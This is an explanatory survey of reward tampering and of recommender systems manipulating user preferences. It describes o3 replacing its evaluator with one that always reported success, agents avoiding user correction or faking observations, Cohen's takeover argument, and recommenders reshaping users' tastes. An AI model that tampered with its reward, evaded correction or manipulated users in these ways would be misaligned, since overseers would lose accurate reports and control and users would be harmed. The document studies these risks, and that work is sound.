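# Reward tampering and preference manipulation by agents that can influence their own training signal

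## Agents that can influence their own training signal

Reward tampering and preference manipulation are two ways a machine-learning system can score better without doing its task better. Such systems learn from a training signal, meaning the rewards, clicks, ratings or approvals used to adjust their behaviour. The signal may come from a program, a sensor, a human judge or a crowd of users, and some systems can influence that source. An agent is any system that chooses actions to raise a numerical objective. It tampers with its reward when it interferes with the program or data that the reward comes from. A system manipulates preferences when it changes what people want, or how they judge, because the change makes them easier to satisfy or predict.

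METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes an agent editing its scorer. METR, an organisation that measures how well AI systems carry out long technical tasks, gave OpenAI's language model o3 a task built on programming-contest problems. A scoring script passed each solution to an evaluator, which reported whether the solution worked. o3 submitted the same trivial program for every problem and, while the script was running, replaced the evaluator with a function that always reported success. Its measured accuracy was 1.0.

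A recommender that cannot replace its evaluator can still influence its reward by changing its users. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses a simulation from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), with ten types of user and ten types of article. The recommender picks an article type for a user, the user clicks with a probability that depends on their tastes, and each click earns a reward of 1. Users who click become more likely to return, and all users become slightly more interested in what they have just seen. Without any safeguard, the recommender gradually attracted the users it could predict and made their tastes even more predictable. The simulation assumes that tastes drift in this way, so the result shows how a recommender behaves when users are changeable, but not how changeable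 real users are.

METR points out, however, that o3 received no reward for its scores on these tests. It treats the behaviour as evidence of a habit that o3 acquired earlier, in training environments that rewarded cheating.

### Reward and the process behind it

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each time step, the agent takes an action, which changes the environment's state, and receives a number called the reward. The agent chooses actions according to a policy, π(a | s), which gives the probability of taking action a in state s. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, R₁ + R₂ + … + R_m, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return. This set-up is called a Markov decision process (MDP), where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

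Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the terms with a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds about. The state is the position of the agent and of every object, the actions are steps to a neighbouring cell, and the reward at time t is

R_t = (diamonds in the goal area) − (rocks in the goal area).

Walking towards a distant diamond earns no reward at first, but it is still the right move because a diamond in the goal area gives reward at every later step, and training optimises the policy for total reward. The horizon is the number of future steps an action is optimised for, and a system with a horizon of one step is myopic. The horizon matters for manipulation because a recommender cannot make a user addicted with a single recommendation, but might over hundreds.

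In practice, a process in the agent's own world produces its reward, although textbook accounts place the reward outside that world. Everitt and colleagues list the usual parts of this process: an implemented reward function, typically a program on a nearby computer; sensors or other channels that feed the function information about the state; and often some way for a user to correct the function later. These parts are all physical, so a sufficiently capable agent may be able to reach them. The single reward of an ordinary MDP therefore has to be split into an observed reward, which is the number the agent receives from the reward process, and an intended reward, which is the number that would have encouraged the task the designers had in mind.

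An agent can earn reward without doing what its designers intended, even when nobody tampers with the reward signal. For example, a cleaning robot whose reward increases as visible clutter decreases can earn it by pushing the clutter under a table.

### Tampering and gaming

The best-known case of a harmless-looking gap between the reward and the intended goal is the boat in CoastRunners, a racing game. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells it among 26 anecdotes of unexpected machine behaviour. The researchers who trained the boat used the game's score as the reward, expecting that a high score would mean a finished race. But the game also gives points for knocking over targets, and the boat found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It circled there, on fire and colliding with other boats, and scored on average 20 percent more than human players. The boat exploited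 a flaw in the reward function without changing the function itself.

Everitt and colleagues define reward tampering as an agent's inappropriate influence on its own reward process, which includes the code of the reward function, the information the function receives and the feedback that updates it. They call it feedback tampering when the agent works through the feedback, for instance by forging a software update that replaces its reward function with one that always returns the maximum reward. One of their examples of reward tampering is based on a real bug in some versions of Super Mario, which lets a player make the console run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves. An agent that found the sequence could give itself any score, though such an agent is so far hypothetical. They also cite rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre, which pressed a lever until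 they forgot to eat and sleep.

The right fix depends on whether an agent exploits a badly specified reward or tampers with the evaluator itself. Rewarding agents for finishing the race could have fixed the CoastRunners benchmark. A better evaluator would not have helped METR against o3, because o3 could have replaced it just as easily. A single act of tampering can also persist and compound over many rounds when agents rewrite their own harness, the code around the model that supplies its tools and checks, because each version inherits the previous one's changes. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) examines such agents.

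Usage in the field is looser than these definitions. METR calls any cheating by a model "reward hacking", and Dharna and colleagues use the phrase interchangeably with "specification gaming" to mean any effective but unintended way of getting reward. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) uses both terms only for exploiting a misspecified objective, and calls direct manipulation of the reward channel "wireheading" or "reward tampering". *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) classifies tampering as reward hacking but places it, along with rewriting tests, at a separate level because the system is altering the medium through which people oversee it.

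The same survey places "camera-angle hacks" on that level. In a 2017 experiment, human judges watched video clips of a simulated robot hand and chose the clip in which it came closer to grasping an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. This could be classed as either a flaw in the specification or interference with the judges' evidence. According to Everitt and colleagues, designers assume certain conditions under which the implemented reward function will come to match the intended one, and an agent tampers when it makes one of those conditions fail. By this test, the hand tampered if the designers counted on an unobstructed view, but exploited a flaw in the specification if they never considered the view. An observer who knows only the states, actions and rewards cannot tell which of these happened.

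The same question arises on a larger scale with human users. Everitt and colleagues wrote in 2021 that existing agents mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering, with social media algorithms as a possible exception. They argued that if these algorithms are meant to serve useful content but influence users' emotions to collect more "likes", they already tamper with their reward process. Users who click are part of that process, much as o3's evaluator was.

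### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

A recommender must do more than change people to count as manipulative, and philosophers disagree on what else is required. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts the existing definitions along four axes.

The incentive axis concerns whether changing a person's behaviour, beliefs or preferences would increase the system's reward in training. Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent when it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, and they add that this implies nothing about the machine's mind or moral status. Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. It distinguishes manipulation from persuasion, where the other party generally knows what is happening. Harm is harder to define. For example,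 changing the default on an organ-donor form can greatly increase registrations by exploiting people's inertia, and it is debatable whether that wrongs anybody.

Research on reward tampering and preference manipulation explains both through the agent's incentives. A recommender gains just as much from making users' tastes predictable whether or not they notice the change, and whether the new tastes are better or worse. Covertness and harm therefore do not help explain why a system would learn to change its users, though harm matters when deciding which changes to prevent. Farquhar and colleagues adopt a reduced notion of intent, in which an agent influences something intentionally if it has an incentive to influence it and does so. This convention can be applied without inspecting the agent's inner workings.

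Too little data, too little training or a poor local optimum can keep a system from learning to manipulate, even when manipulation would increase its reward. Manipulation can also arise without an incentive, since a language model may pick up manipulative phrasing by imitating text from the internet. Carroll and colleagues nonetheless expect that training incentives would account for a significant portion of the manipulation that systems learn in practice. Simulations confirm that ordinary training methods can produce manipulation. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021) trained a recommender with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action, and it learned a policy that changed the content preferences of its simulated users.

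### Causal influence diagrams

Whether an incentive can exist depends on which variables affect which others, and a causal influence diagram shows these relationships as a graph. The graph has no loops and has three types of node: decisions, which the agent makes; utilities, which the agent is optimised for; and everything else. Arrows into a decision are information links, which show what the agent can observe when it decides. All other arrows represent causal influence. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a system that recommends a daily calorie intake. The right intake depends on how active the person is, but the system sees only a step count, so the diagram has an information link from the step count and none from physical activity.

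Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, need only three nodes for a recommender. The decision D is whether to show political or apolitical posts, O is the user's opinion after reading them, and the utility U is the number of clicks. There are three arrows:

- D → O, because posts can change opinions
- D → U, because some posts attract more clicks than others
- O → U, because what people click on depends on what they think

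The graph contains no quantities, so we have to add some to derive an incentive from it. Suppose that political posts leave the user agitated and apolitical posts leave the user calm. To use invented numbers, an agitated user clicks on 8 political posts in a session, while a calm user clicks on 5 political posts or 6 apolitical ones, depending on which the system shows. The optimal policy is to show political posts, which get 8 clicks.

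If the agent still showed political posts but the user held the opinion that apolitical posts would have produced, clicks would fall from 8 to 5. The agent gains those three clicks only through the user's opinion, and because the difference is not zero, it has a control incentive on opinion. In this example, the incentive also determines which posts the agent chooses, since apolitical posts would win by 6 clicks to 5 if no post could agitate the user.

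In general, an agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X, given what it observes, if some decision d makes the expected value of U_{X_d} differ from the expected value of U under every optimal policy. Here U is the agent's utility, and U_{X_d} is the utility that results when X takes the value it would have had under decision d, while everything else follows from the decision the agent actually made. The incentive is called instrumental because X is a means to utility, so the agent can gain from agitation even if nobody assigned a value to it.

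Everitt, Carey and colleagues prove that one can check whether such an incentive is possible by inspecting the diagram. A diagram with a single decision D admits a control incentive on a variable X if and only if a directed path runs from D through X to a utility node. There can be no incentive if D has no path to X, because changing the decision then leaves X as it was, or if X has no path to a utility node, because changing X then leaves the utility as it was. For any diagram that does have such a path, they show how to construct relationships between the variables under which the incentive appears.

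In that theorem, "admits" means that a graph with such a path allows an incentive but does not guarantee one. If the recommender's political posts got 7 clicks from everybody, agitated or calm, the graph would be the same, since an arrow only means that one variable may depend on another. But swapping in the calm opinion would no longer change the clicks, so there would be no control incentive. A missing path, however, rules out the incentive under any numbers. This is why Everitt and colleagues, in their work on reward tampering, use diagrams only to show that an incentive is absent. A designer can rule out the incentive by breaking the path, either between the posts and the opinion or between the opinion and whatever the agent is optimised for.

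A proof that an incentive is absent holds only if the arrows left out of the diagram are really absent. Leaving out D → O assumes that posts do not change opinions at all, and there is evidence against that. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Moving from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and shifted political opinions in a conservative direction. Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) reports that nearly 5,000 people took part and that the effects persisted after users returned to the chronological feed. This persistence may explain why earlier experiments with Meta, which switched an algorithm off, found little change in attitudes. The experiment on X supports arrows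 from the feed to opinions and to engagement. A control incentive also requires an arrow from opinions to engagement, and the experiment does not establish that engagement rose because opinions had changed.

The method has other limits. A diagram doesn't show how strong an incentive is, and the method assumes the causal relationships are known. Carroll and colleagues add that it is often unclear what the nodes should be, because nobody has a clean way to separate a person's preferences from their beliefs. The definition of a control incentive also excludes side effects. If every optimal policy happens to shift opinions but clicks do not depend on those opinions, there is no control incentive on opinion, even though opinions still shift.

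### Delicate states

A control incentive is usually desirable. The diamond agent, for example, would be useless without its incentive to control the position of the diamonds. Farquhar and colleagues use the term "delicate state" for parts of the world where such an incentive is dangerous. A state is delicate if it is both subtle (it is hard to specify a reward for it) and manipulable (deliberate influence can easily do harm). Whether non-deliberate influence does harm is a separate property, called stability. Farquhar and colleagues give five reasons why a state may be subtle.

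| Reason | Why a reward for the state is not available | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not ordered | No ethical ranking of its values exists, or it would be wrong to codify one | A person's political views |
| Vague | A ranking may exist, but one would not trust the designers to write it down | Which tastes are good for a user to have |
| Unenforceable | The reward can be stated, but a change in the state disables it | The program that computes the reward |
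| Illegal | The law forbids rewarding influence on it | The market price of an asset |
| Structural | The designers leave it out on purpose, to keep roles apart | A performance measure that another agent uses |

Leaving the delicate state out of the reward does not remove the incentive to change it. In the simulated recommender, the click reward does not directly depend on users' tastes, but the agent still has an incentive to change them because tastes affect clicks.

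Implemented reward functions qualify as delicate because a penalty for editing them is hard to enforce when the agent can edit the penalty too. They are also clearly manipulable, since o3 needed only a few lines of code to tamper with one. User preferences qualify because they have at best a vague ordering. Nobody would want to list the tastes that a recommender should instil, and people would be more alarmed by a company that wrote such a list than by one that only counted clicks. Whether preferences are manipulable depends on the people who hold them, and some preferences will be more manipulable than others.

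Krueger, Maharaj and Leike distinguish two ways a recommender can change the data it receives. It can change who its users are, or it can change what a given user is interested in. Farquhar and colleagues treat only users' interests as delicate. They consider it fair for a system to win loyal users through good service, so they leave the incentive to do so in place. The mathematics does not require this choice, and it is open to doubt. Krueger and colleagues illustrate a changing user base with a media outlet whose inflammatory content attracts people with extreme views and drives moderate readers away, which may look like an improvement in the recommender's performance.

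## How reward tampering arises in reinforcement learning

An agent can interfere with any part of its reward process. A cleaning robot, for example, could edit the program that scores it, keep its owner from correcting the program, or tape a photograph of a clean floor over the camera. Each raises the observed reward without cleaning the floor.

### A reward function that can change

An ordinary MDP has no room for such interference, because its reward function never changes. Everitt and colleagues make room for it by giving the function adjustable parameters. The observed reward at time t is

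R_t = R(S_t; Θ_t),

where S_t is the state of the environment and Θ_t stands for the parameters of the implemented reward function at that moment. The intended reward has the same form but uses Θ_*, the parameters the designers had in mind:

R*_t = R(S_t; Θ_*).

The probability distribution P(Θ_{t+1} | Θ_t, Θ_*, S_t, A_t) describes how the settings change from one step to the next. It depends on Θ_* because a user who knows what they want may correct the program. It also depends on the agent's action A_t, because the agent may alter the program directly (tampering with the function) or influence whether and how the user corrects it (tampering with the feedback).

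In the causal influence diagram of this model, an action can affect the next reward through the world (A₁ → S₂ → R₂) and through the settings (A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂). Both paths also lead to later rewards, since the state and the settings carry over. Users benefit from the path through the world and rarely care about the settings for their own sake. But a standard agent maximises the expected sum of observed rewards, and a point gained through Θ₂ adds as much to that sum as a point gained through S₂. The diagram therefore admits a control incentive on the settings.

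The agent has no incentive to tamper if the implemented reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state, because no change to its settings could increase the reward. This exception is little use to designers because an agent cannot learn any task from a function that gives every state the same reward.

### Rocks and diamonds with changeable rewards

Everitt and colleagues build the model into their grid of rocks and diamonds. The reward now depends on two parameters:

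R_t = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area).

Each parameter is either +1 or −1 and has its own tile on the grid, which flips the parameter when the agent stands on it. A third tile holds the user, who sets Θ_diamond to +1 and Θ_rock to −1 whenever the agent visits. These are the intended values, but the grid starts with the opposite ones, so at first the agent gains reward for rocks and loses it for diamonds. The designers assume that the agent will pass the user on its way and stay off the parameter tiles. If it does both, it gathers diamonds.

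The grid holds one diamond and two rocks. Assuming all three fit in the goal area, we can calculate the agent's maximum reward per step under each setting, and the intended reward for the arrangement that achieves it.

| Θ_diamond, Θ_rock | How the agent gets this setting | Best arrangement of the goal area | Observed reward per step | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, −1 | Visits the user | The diamond | 1 | 1 |
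| −1, +1 | Avoids the user | Both rocks | 2 | −2 |
| +1, +1 | Avoids the user and flips the diamond parameter | The diamond and both rocks | 3 | −1 |
| −1, −1 | Avoids the user and flips the rock parameter | Nothing | 0 | 0 |

A standard agent therefore walks around the user, steps on the diamond tile and pushes everything into the goal area. Everitt and colleagues conclude that an optimal standard agent sets both parameters to +1 and collects both kinds of object. The agent could do this even if it understood what the user wants. If it predicted the user's correction perfectly, it would use that prediction to avoid being corrected.

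Avoiding the user is already tampering because it breaks one of the designers' conditions. It raises the observed reward from 1 to 2, and flipping the diamond parameter adds another point. But the agent that only avoids the user gets the lowest intended reward, −2 per step. An agent can therefore do serious damage to the task without changing its reward function, as long as it can keep anyone from repairing a faulty one.

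Whether the agent gains by flipping the parameter depends on its horizon. Suppose, for simplicity, that flipping the parameter and fetching the diamond take 10 extra steps, during which the agent receives no reward. The agent gives up 2 points at each of those steps and afterwards earns 3 points per step instead of 2. It gains overall if more than 20 steps remain once it has done both, so a myopic agent would have no reason to flip the parameter.

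### False observations and the delusion box

An agent can falsify the reward function's input without tampering with the function or the user. Everitt and colleagues model this by adding an observation, O_t = O(S_t; Θ^O_t), where the parameter Θ^O_t describes how the observation relates to the features of the world that matter for the task. Some variation in this relationship is harmless, such as the change in a robot's camera view when it turns its head. The agent tampers when it changes the relationship beyond the range that the designers intended. The incentive to do so runs along the path A₁ → Θ^O₂ → O₂ → R₂.

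In a third version of the grid, the agent sees only four cells at a time, and its reward is the number of diamonds in its latest observation of the goal area. Each visit to one particular tile adds a fake diamond to the agent's view, where it stays in the same position as the agent moves. After four visits, every cell in view appears to hold a diamond, but a fifth visit would remove all the fakes. The agent therefore gets the most reward by visiting the tile four times and then walking to the goal area.

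Ring and Orseau described the general case in 2011 with their "delusion box", a device that changes the agent's observations before the agent receives them. Formally, the box is a function d: O → O from observations to observations that the agent can choose. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) recounts their argument that a reinforcement-learning agent would use the box because it would then receive the maximum reward of 1 at every step, whereas its average reward without the box would be below 1.

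Even an unlikely opportunity to tamper can be worth looking for if the agent has enough steps left, so it does not need to be sure that such a box exists. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent averages 0.8 reward per step by honest work and sees a 10 percent chance of finding a box if it searches for 100 steps. The agent gives up 80 points of reward to search. If it finds a box, it gains an extra 0.2 at every later step. The expected gain is therefore 0.02 per step, and searching raises its expected total reward if more than 4,000 steps remain afterward.

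Ring and Orseau extend the argument to agents that seek a goal or try to predict their observations. A predictor would use the box because, as *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains, its observations are easier to predict than the real environment's. Ring and Orseau expect that an agent that seeks knowledge would not use the box consistently, because it looks for unfamiliar environments. *Model-based Utility Functions* adds that these arguments, though written formally, are not complete proofs.

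An agent has less incentive to falsify observations when its reward function uses the same ones. A robot that covers its only camera with a photograph cannot find its way around, so it may lose more reward later than it gains now. Sharing observations does not prevent tampering in the grid, because an agent that already knows the way to the goal area has little need for further observations. If the reward function has a separate camera, the agent can cover it without losing its own view, and Everitt and colleagues conclude that the net incentive is then stronger.

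### What observed reward cannot reveal

One might hope that an agent could learn to recognise false rewards and ignore them. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, show that it generally cannot do so from the rewards alone. They define a corrupt-reward MDP, which adds a corruption function C to an ordinary MDP:

observed reward in s = C_s(true reward in s).

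The function C_s, which maps the true reward in state s to the observed reward, may leave the reward unchanged in most states. "Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" gives the example of a house robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so C_shower returns 1 whatever the true reward is. The paper's definition of corruption covers any gap between true and observed reward, including one caused by flawed scoring in a boat-racing game, so it is broader than reward tampering.

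The difficulty already appears with two states and rewards of 0 or 1. Suppose that the agent observes a reward of 0 in state A and 1 in state B, and knows that at most one of the states is corrupt. There are three possibilities:

- Neither state is corrupt, and the true rewards are 0 and 1.
- B is corrupt, and both true rewards are 0.
- A is corrupt, and both true rewards are 1.

The agent can rule out only the possibility that A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, since both states would then have to be corrupt. Revisiting the states does not help, because each returns the same number every time. The agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it cannot use observations from other states to detect an inflated reward. If it could read both rewards from each state, and the readings from A and B agreed, it would know the true rewards.

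The general result bounds regret, the amount of true reward an agent loses compared with an optimal agent that knows the environment. If any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy. The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image in which a state worth r is worth 1 − r. The corruption function hides the difference, so the agent sees the same rewards in both environments and behaves the same way. Over 100 steps, a policy that collects 80 points of true reward in one environment collects 20 in the other. The robot could avoid the shower and bake cakes instead, but it cannot rule out that the reward for cakes is corrupt and the reward for showering is real.

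This result may seem too pessimistic because it allows every kind of corruption, so the 2017 paper also considers much easier environments. In these, the agent cannot get trapped, can stay in any state it likes, and finds high rewards in many places, and only a few states are corrupt. The paper studies an agent that treats observed reward as evidence about the true reward, not as the quantity to maximise. Even this agent can come close to the maximum loss. After exploring, it settles in the state that looks best, but in another possible environment with the same observed rewards, that state is the worst. With 10 states that might be corrupt, its average loss in that environment approaches 0.9 per step, out of a possible 1.

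These are worst cases, and further assumptions can rule them out. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski et al., 2019) proves that an agent can solve the problem when the corruption is "spiky" enough, which loosely means that false rewards stand out sharply from those around them. The paper's algorithm found the corrupt states in two simple gridworlds and learned the optimal policy. However, someone must know in advance that the corruption is spiky, and looking for spikes would not catch an agent whose tampering produces no sharp jumps in reward.

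### The argument that advanced agents would intervene

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced agent that cannot tell what its reward stands for might try to find out, and that this would lead it to tamper with the reward. People send a reward to indicate that something about the world satisfies them, and they leave the agent to work out what that is. The agent may conclude that sending the reward was itself what satisfied them, and no observation can refute this.

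Suppose a person rewards a room-tidying robot by pressing a button when a room is tidy. The robot can explain its past rewards by the tidy rooms or by the button presses, and both explanations fit equally well because the two have always occurred together. To test which is right, the robot can press the button in an untidy room. It still receives the reward, which shows that the reward comes from the button press rather than the tidiness. From then on, the robot gets the most reward by controlling the button.

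Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* states and defends each of the paper's six assumptions, and discusses agents for which they might fail.

| Assumption | What it adds to the argument | Where it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does | It thinks of the possibility that the signal itself is the goal | An agent that earns high reward without asking where reward comes from |
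| 2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on them | It tests the possibility if a test is worthwhile | An agent built to be pessimistic, or one held close to human behaviour |
| 3. It has no large built-in bias against the signal as the goal | It does not dismiss the possibility untested | An agent that has only ever seen chessboards |
| 4. A test is possible, and cheap whichever hypothesis is true | It has little reason not to run the test | A myopic agent, or one that has stopped learning |
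| 5. If no theoretical argument could rule out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it | It can find some way to take control of its reward | An agent sealed in a room with its operator until the episode ends |
| 6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker one at any game it is possible to win | People cannot stop it | An agent no more capable than the people around it |

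The last two assumptions make tampering catastrophic. An agent with a long horizon gains by making sure that nobody ever takes the button away, which requires control over resources and infrastructure that people also need. The Decoder, a technology news site, concludes in its summary of the paper that deploying such an agent "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity". Cohen limits the claim to agents capable of taking over the world, and does not expect merely human-level AI to be an existential risk in itself.

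The third assumption is among the easier ones to doubt. For an agent that has only played chess, the hypothesis that reward comes from winning is far simpler than one involving the Earth, a computer and a memory cell that records the result. Cohen grants that such an agent could be strongly biased towards winning. But an agent that does useful work in the economy already needs a model of the real world, and the machinery of reward is one of the objects in that world. Cohen also expects developers to give many agents such a model ready-made. An agent would therefore plausibly consider the reward signal as a possible goal, though a designer might still find a way to bias it against doing so.

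Cohen gives the assumptions generous odds of failing, but still estimates only a 10 percent chance that at least one of them fails for every dangerously advanced agent. After adding other ways humanity might escape, such as effective laws, Cohen estimates a chance of survival of at most 61 percent. These numbers are one person's judgements, not experimental results. The paper's argument also concerns an idealised agent that compares explicit hypotheses about its goal, and training may not produce such agents.

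Cohen disagrees with Everitt and colleagues about the source of the danger. If designers give an agent a known reward function, the agent does not need to learn a model of that function. Without a model in which the function can change, the agent will not plan to change it, so Cohen considers tampering with the function a "phantom" problem for agents that plan with a model of the world. The remaining problem is interference with the observations from which the agent learns about its goal. Cohen's criticism does not apply to the rocks-and-diamonds agent, because its model includes the parameter tiles and their effect on its reward.

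### Turner's objection

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that a trained agent does not aim for reward. He was objecting to a general assumption in the field, but his objection is directly relevant to the first of Cohen's assumptions. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. He expects that reinforcement learning will not usually produce such agents.

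Turner's argument concentrates on policy-gradient methods, which adjust the network directly so that actions followed by high reward become more likely in similar situations. If a person presses a reward button whenever an agent puts rubbish in a bin, each press strengthens the computations active in the network at that moment, which probably concerned rubbish and bins. The agent may later learn that the button exists and what it does, but training has never strengthened a tendency to seek out the button, so Turner sees no reason why the agent would start.

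Such an agent may even have a reason not to press the button. If it aims to clear up rubbish, and can foresee that pressing the button would make it care about button presses instead, it can also foresee that less rubbish would end up in the bin.

Turner argues that selecting for high reward in training need not produce agents that seek reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that aim to maximise it. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal that is also the only red object, training selects for reaching red objects as strongly as it selects for getting reward. He also sets aside theorems showing that some algorithms converge on the policy with the highest reward, because these theorems assume that the agent keeps trying every action, and a real agent that did so would soon destroy itself.

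These points show that an agent may not adopt reward as its goal, but they do not show that it is unlikely to. If past rewards fit many goals equally well, reward itself is one of those goals. Turner's expectation also depends on the agent not finding the button early. He accepts that an agent that pressed it by chance would become more likely to press it again. The behavior of the rats that pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains fits Turner's account as well as Cohen's, because each press was rewarded.

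Turner accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans to maximise reward over all computable environments, would seize control of its reward, but he denies that it resembles the systems people train in practice. In 2025 he conceded that language models, which learn from human text before any reinforcement learning begins, may already have thoughts about reward that training can then strengthen. He thinks evidence should settle the question.

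Cohen replies that some tasks cannot be done well without deliberately pursuing reward. For example, an agent that gets 50 attempts at each of a long series of unfamiliar video games can do well only by treating early rewards as evidence of what counts as success, testing where they come from, and acting on what it finds. An agent that has learned this strategy for games would at least consider it elsewhere, and would discover that it works there too. Turner also points out that people are shaped by reward in the brain but mostly do not pursue it for its own sake. Cohen answers that people have many innate drives, so they are poor evidence about a system that learns its goals entirely from reward.

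The video-game example shows that a capable agent must be able to reason about where reward comes from. But a player can use the score to work out a game's rules without wanting to edit the score. The example doesn't show what the agent would do in cases where reward no longer indicates success at the task, and Cohen's conclusion holds only if the agent's habit of following reward carries over to those cases.

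Part of the dispute comes from the word "goal". *two notions of a goal* distinguishes the states an agent acts to reach from the measure of success that shapes the agent during learning. The two are easy to tell apart after training, when the agent still acts but reward no longer changes it. An agent that never stops learning acts and is shaped by reward at the same time. Cohen's argument is about agents that keep learning, while Turner's most easily fits a network that has finished training.

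The two positions differ most over opportunities to tamper that never came up in training. Cohen would expect a sufficiently capable agent with a long horizon to look for them, test them when doing so would sacrifice little reward, and take them when they raise its reward. More capable agents should therefore tamper more, even if they never did so in training. On Turner's account, an agent's history matters more than its capability. An agent rewarded only for honest work should pass up a new opportunity, while one rewarded for cheating should cheat again in similar situations, even when cheating earns no reward. METR's explanation that o3 replaced its evaluator because earlier training had rewarded cheating fits this account. An agent can therefore be dangerous on Turner's account without having reward as its goal.

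## How recommender systems gain from changing their users

Each item a recommender shows a user, clicked or not, may slightly change what they want next, and the system then picks its next item for this changed user. A click gives the system the same reward whether the user already had the taste behind it or got it from earlier recommendations. Over many recommendations, the system can therefore get more reward by changing the user's tastes first.

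### Reward from a person who changes

To describe people who change in this way, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the ordinary MDP to a dynamic-reward MDP:

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, {R_θ}⟩.

S and A are the usual sets of states and actions. Θ is the set of the person's possible cognitive states, and a cognitive state θ includes anything that affects how the person evaluates an action, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ(s, a, s′), which scores the step from s to s′ under action a as the person would in that cognitive state. The transition function T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t) gives the probabilities of the next state and cognitive state. These probabilities depend on the system's action a_t, so the system can influence the person.

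This resembles the changeable reward function that Everitt and colleagues use to model tampering, but their model also has fixed parameters Θ_* that represent what the designers intended. A dynamic-reward MDP has no such standard. One action can have several scores, depending on which version of the person scores it, and somebody has to decide which version counts. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under all the reward functions that the person could come to have.

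Designers of recommenders usually make this decision without noticing it. Each click comes from the user as they are at that moment, so a system that adds up clicks over a horizon of H steps maximises

U_RT = R_{θ_0}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{θ_1}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + … + R_{θ_{H−1}}(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H).

The real-time reward uses the person's judgment of each moment as they live through it. This may seem fair, but the system can influence later judgments because every cognitive state after θ_0 depends on what the system has already done.

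Treating the user's cognitive state as part of the environment's state turns the problem back into an ordinary MDP, but the most natural reward function for that larger MDP is still real-time reward, which scores each step according to the user's cognitive state at that time. This formulation also makes the decision about whose judgement counts harder to see.

Researchers also disagree about whether changing users is a kind of reward tampering. Everitt and colleagues treat users' feedback as part of the reward process. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that the manipulation changes how likely the user is to click but not the function that converts clicks into reward, so they call it "transition tampering". A system that maximises clicks would behave the same way under either description, but the distinction affects which remedies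 apply. Some designs against reward tampering assume that the hidden parameters do not affect what the agent observes next. A recommender violates this assumption because it learns about users' hidden interests from their clicks.

### When influence pays

Carroll and colleagues illustrate real-time reward with a user called Bob. At each step, the system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. Bob scores being shown conspiracy theories at −100 in his natural state and at +100 once he has been influenced.

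Whether influence pays also depends on what Bob's natural self gives the system for doing nothing. A second example from the paper has the same mathematical structure. An AI personal trainer can nudge a tired user to exercise, and the tired user scores being left alone at 10. With that value for Bob, the totals over H steps are

- influencing at every step: −100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2)
- doing nothing: 10H

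| Horizon H | Real-time reward from influencing Bob | Real-time reward from doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

Influencing Bob benefits the system from the third step onwards. Bob's natural self would want the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he became a conspiracy theorist, while his influenced self would want to see nothing else. The problem is therefore normatively ambiguous, but real-time reward favours the influenced Bob because he scores every step except the first. It would also favour the influenced self in the personal trainer's case, although many people would welcome the nudge to exercise and object to the conspiracy theories.

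Carroll and colleagues note that philosophers and economists dispute whether rewards can be added up over time and whether both Bobs score on the same scale. A defender of real-time reward has to assume both to argue that, if the numbers are right, Bob really does gain from being influenced. Letting the natural Bob demand a larger penalty when the horizon is longer would not help, because the influenced Bob could raise his own score in response, and the two could keep raising their numbers forever. Clicks make matters worse, since a user who would hate to be influenced can register this only by not clicking or by leaving. The 100 points that the system loses from Bob's objection might show up in a click count as a single missing click.

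### How the horizon changes the incentive

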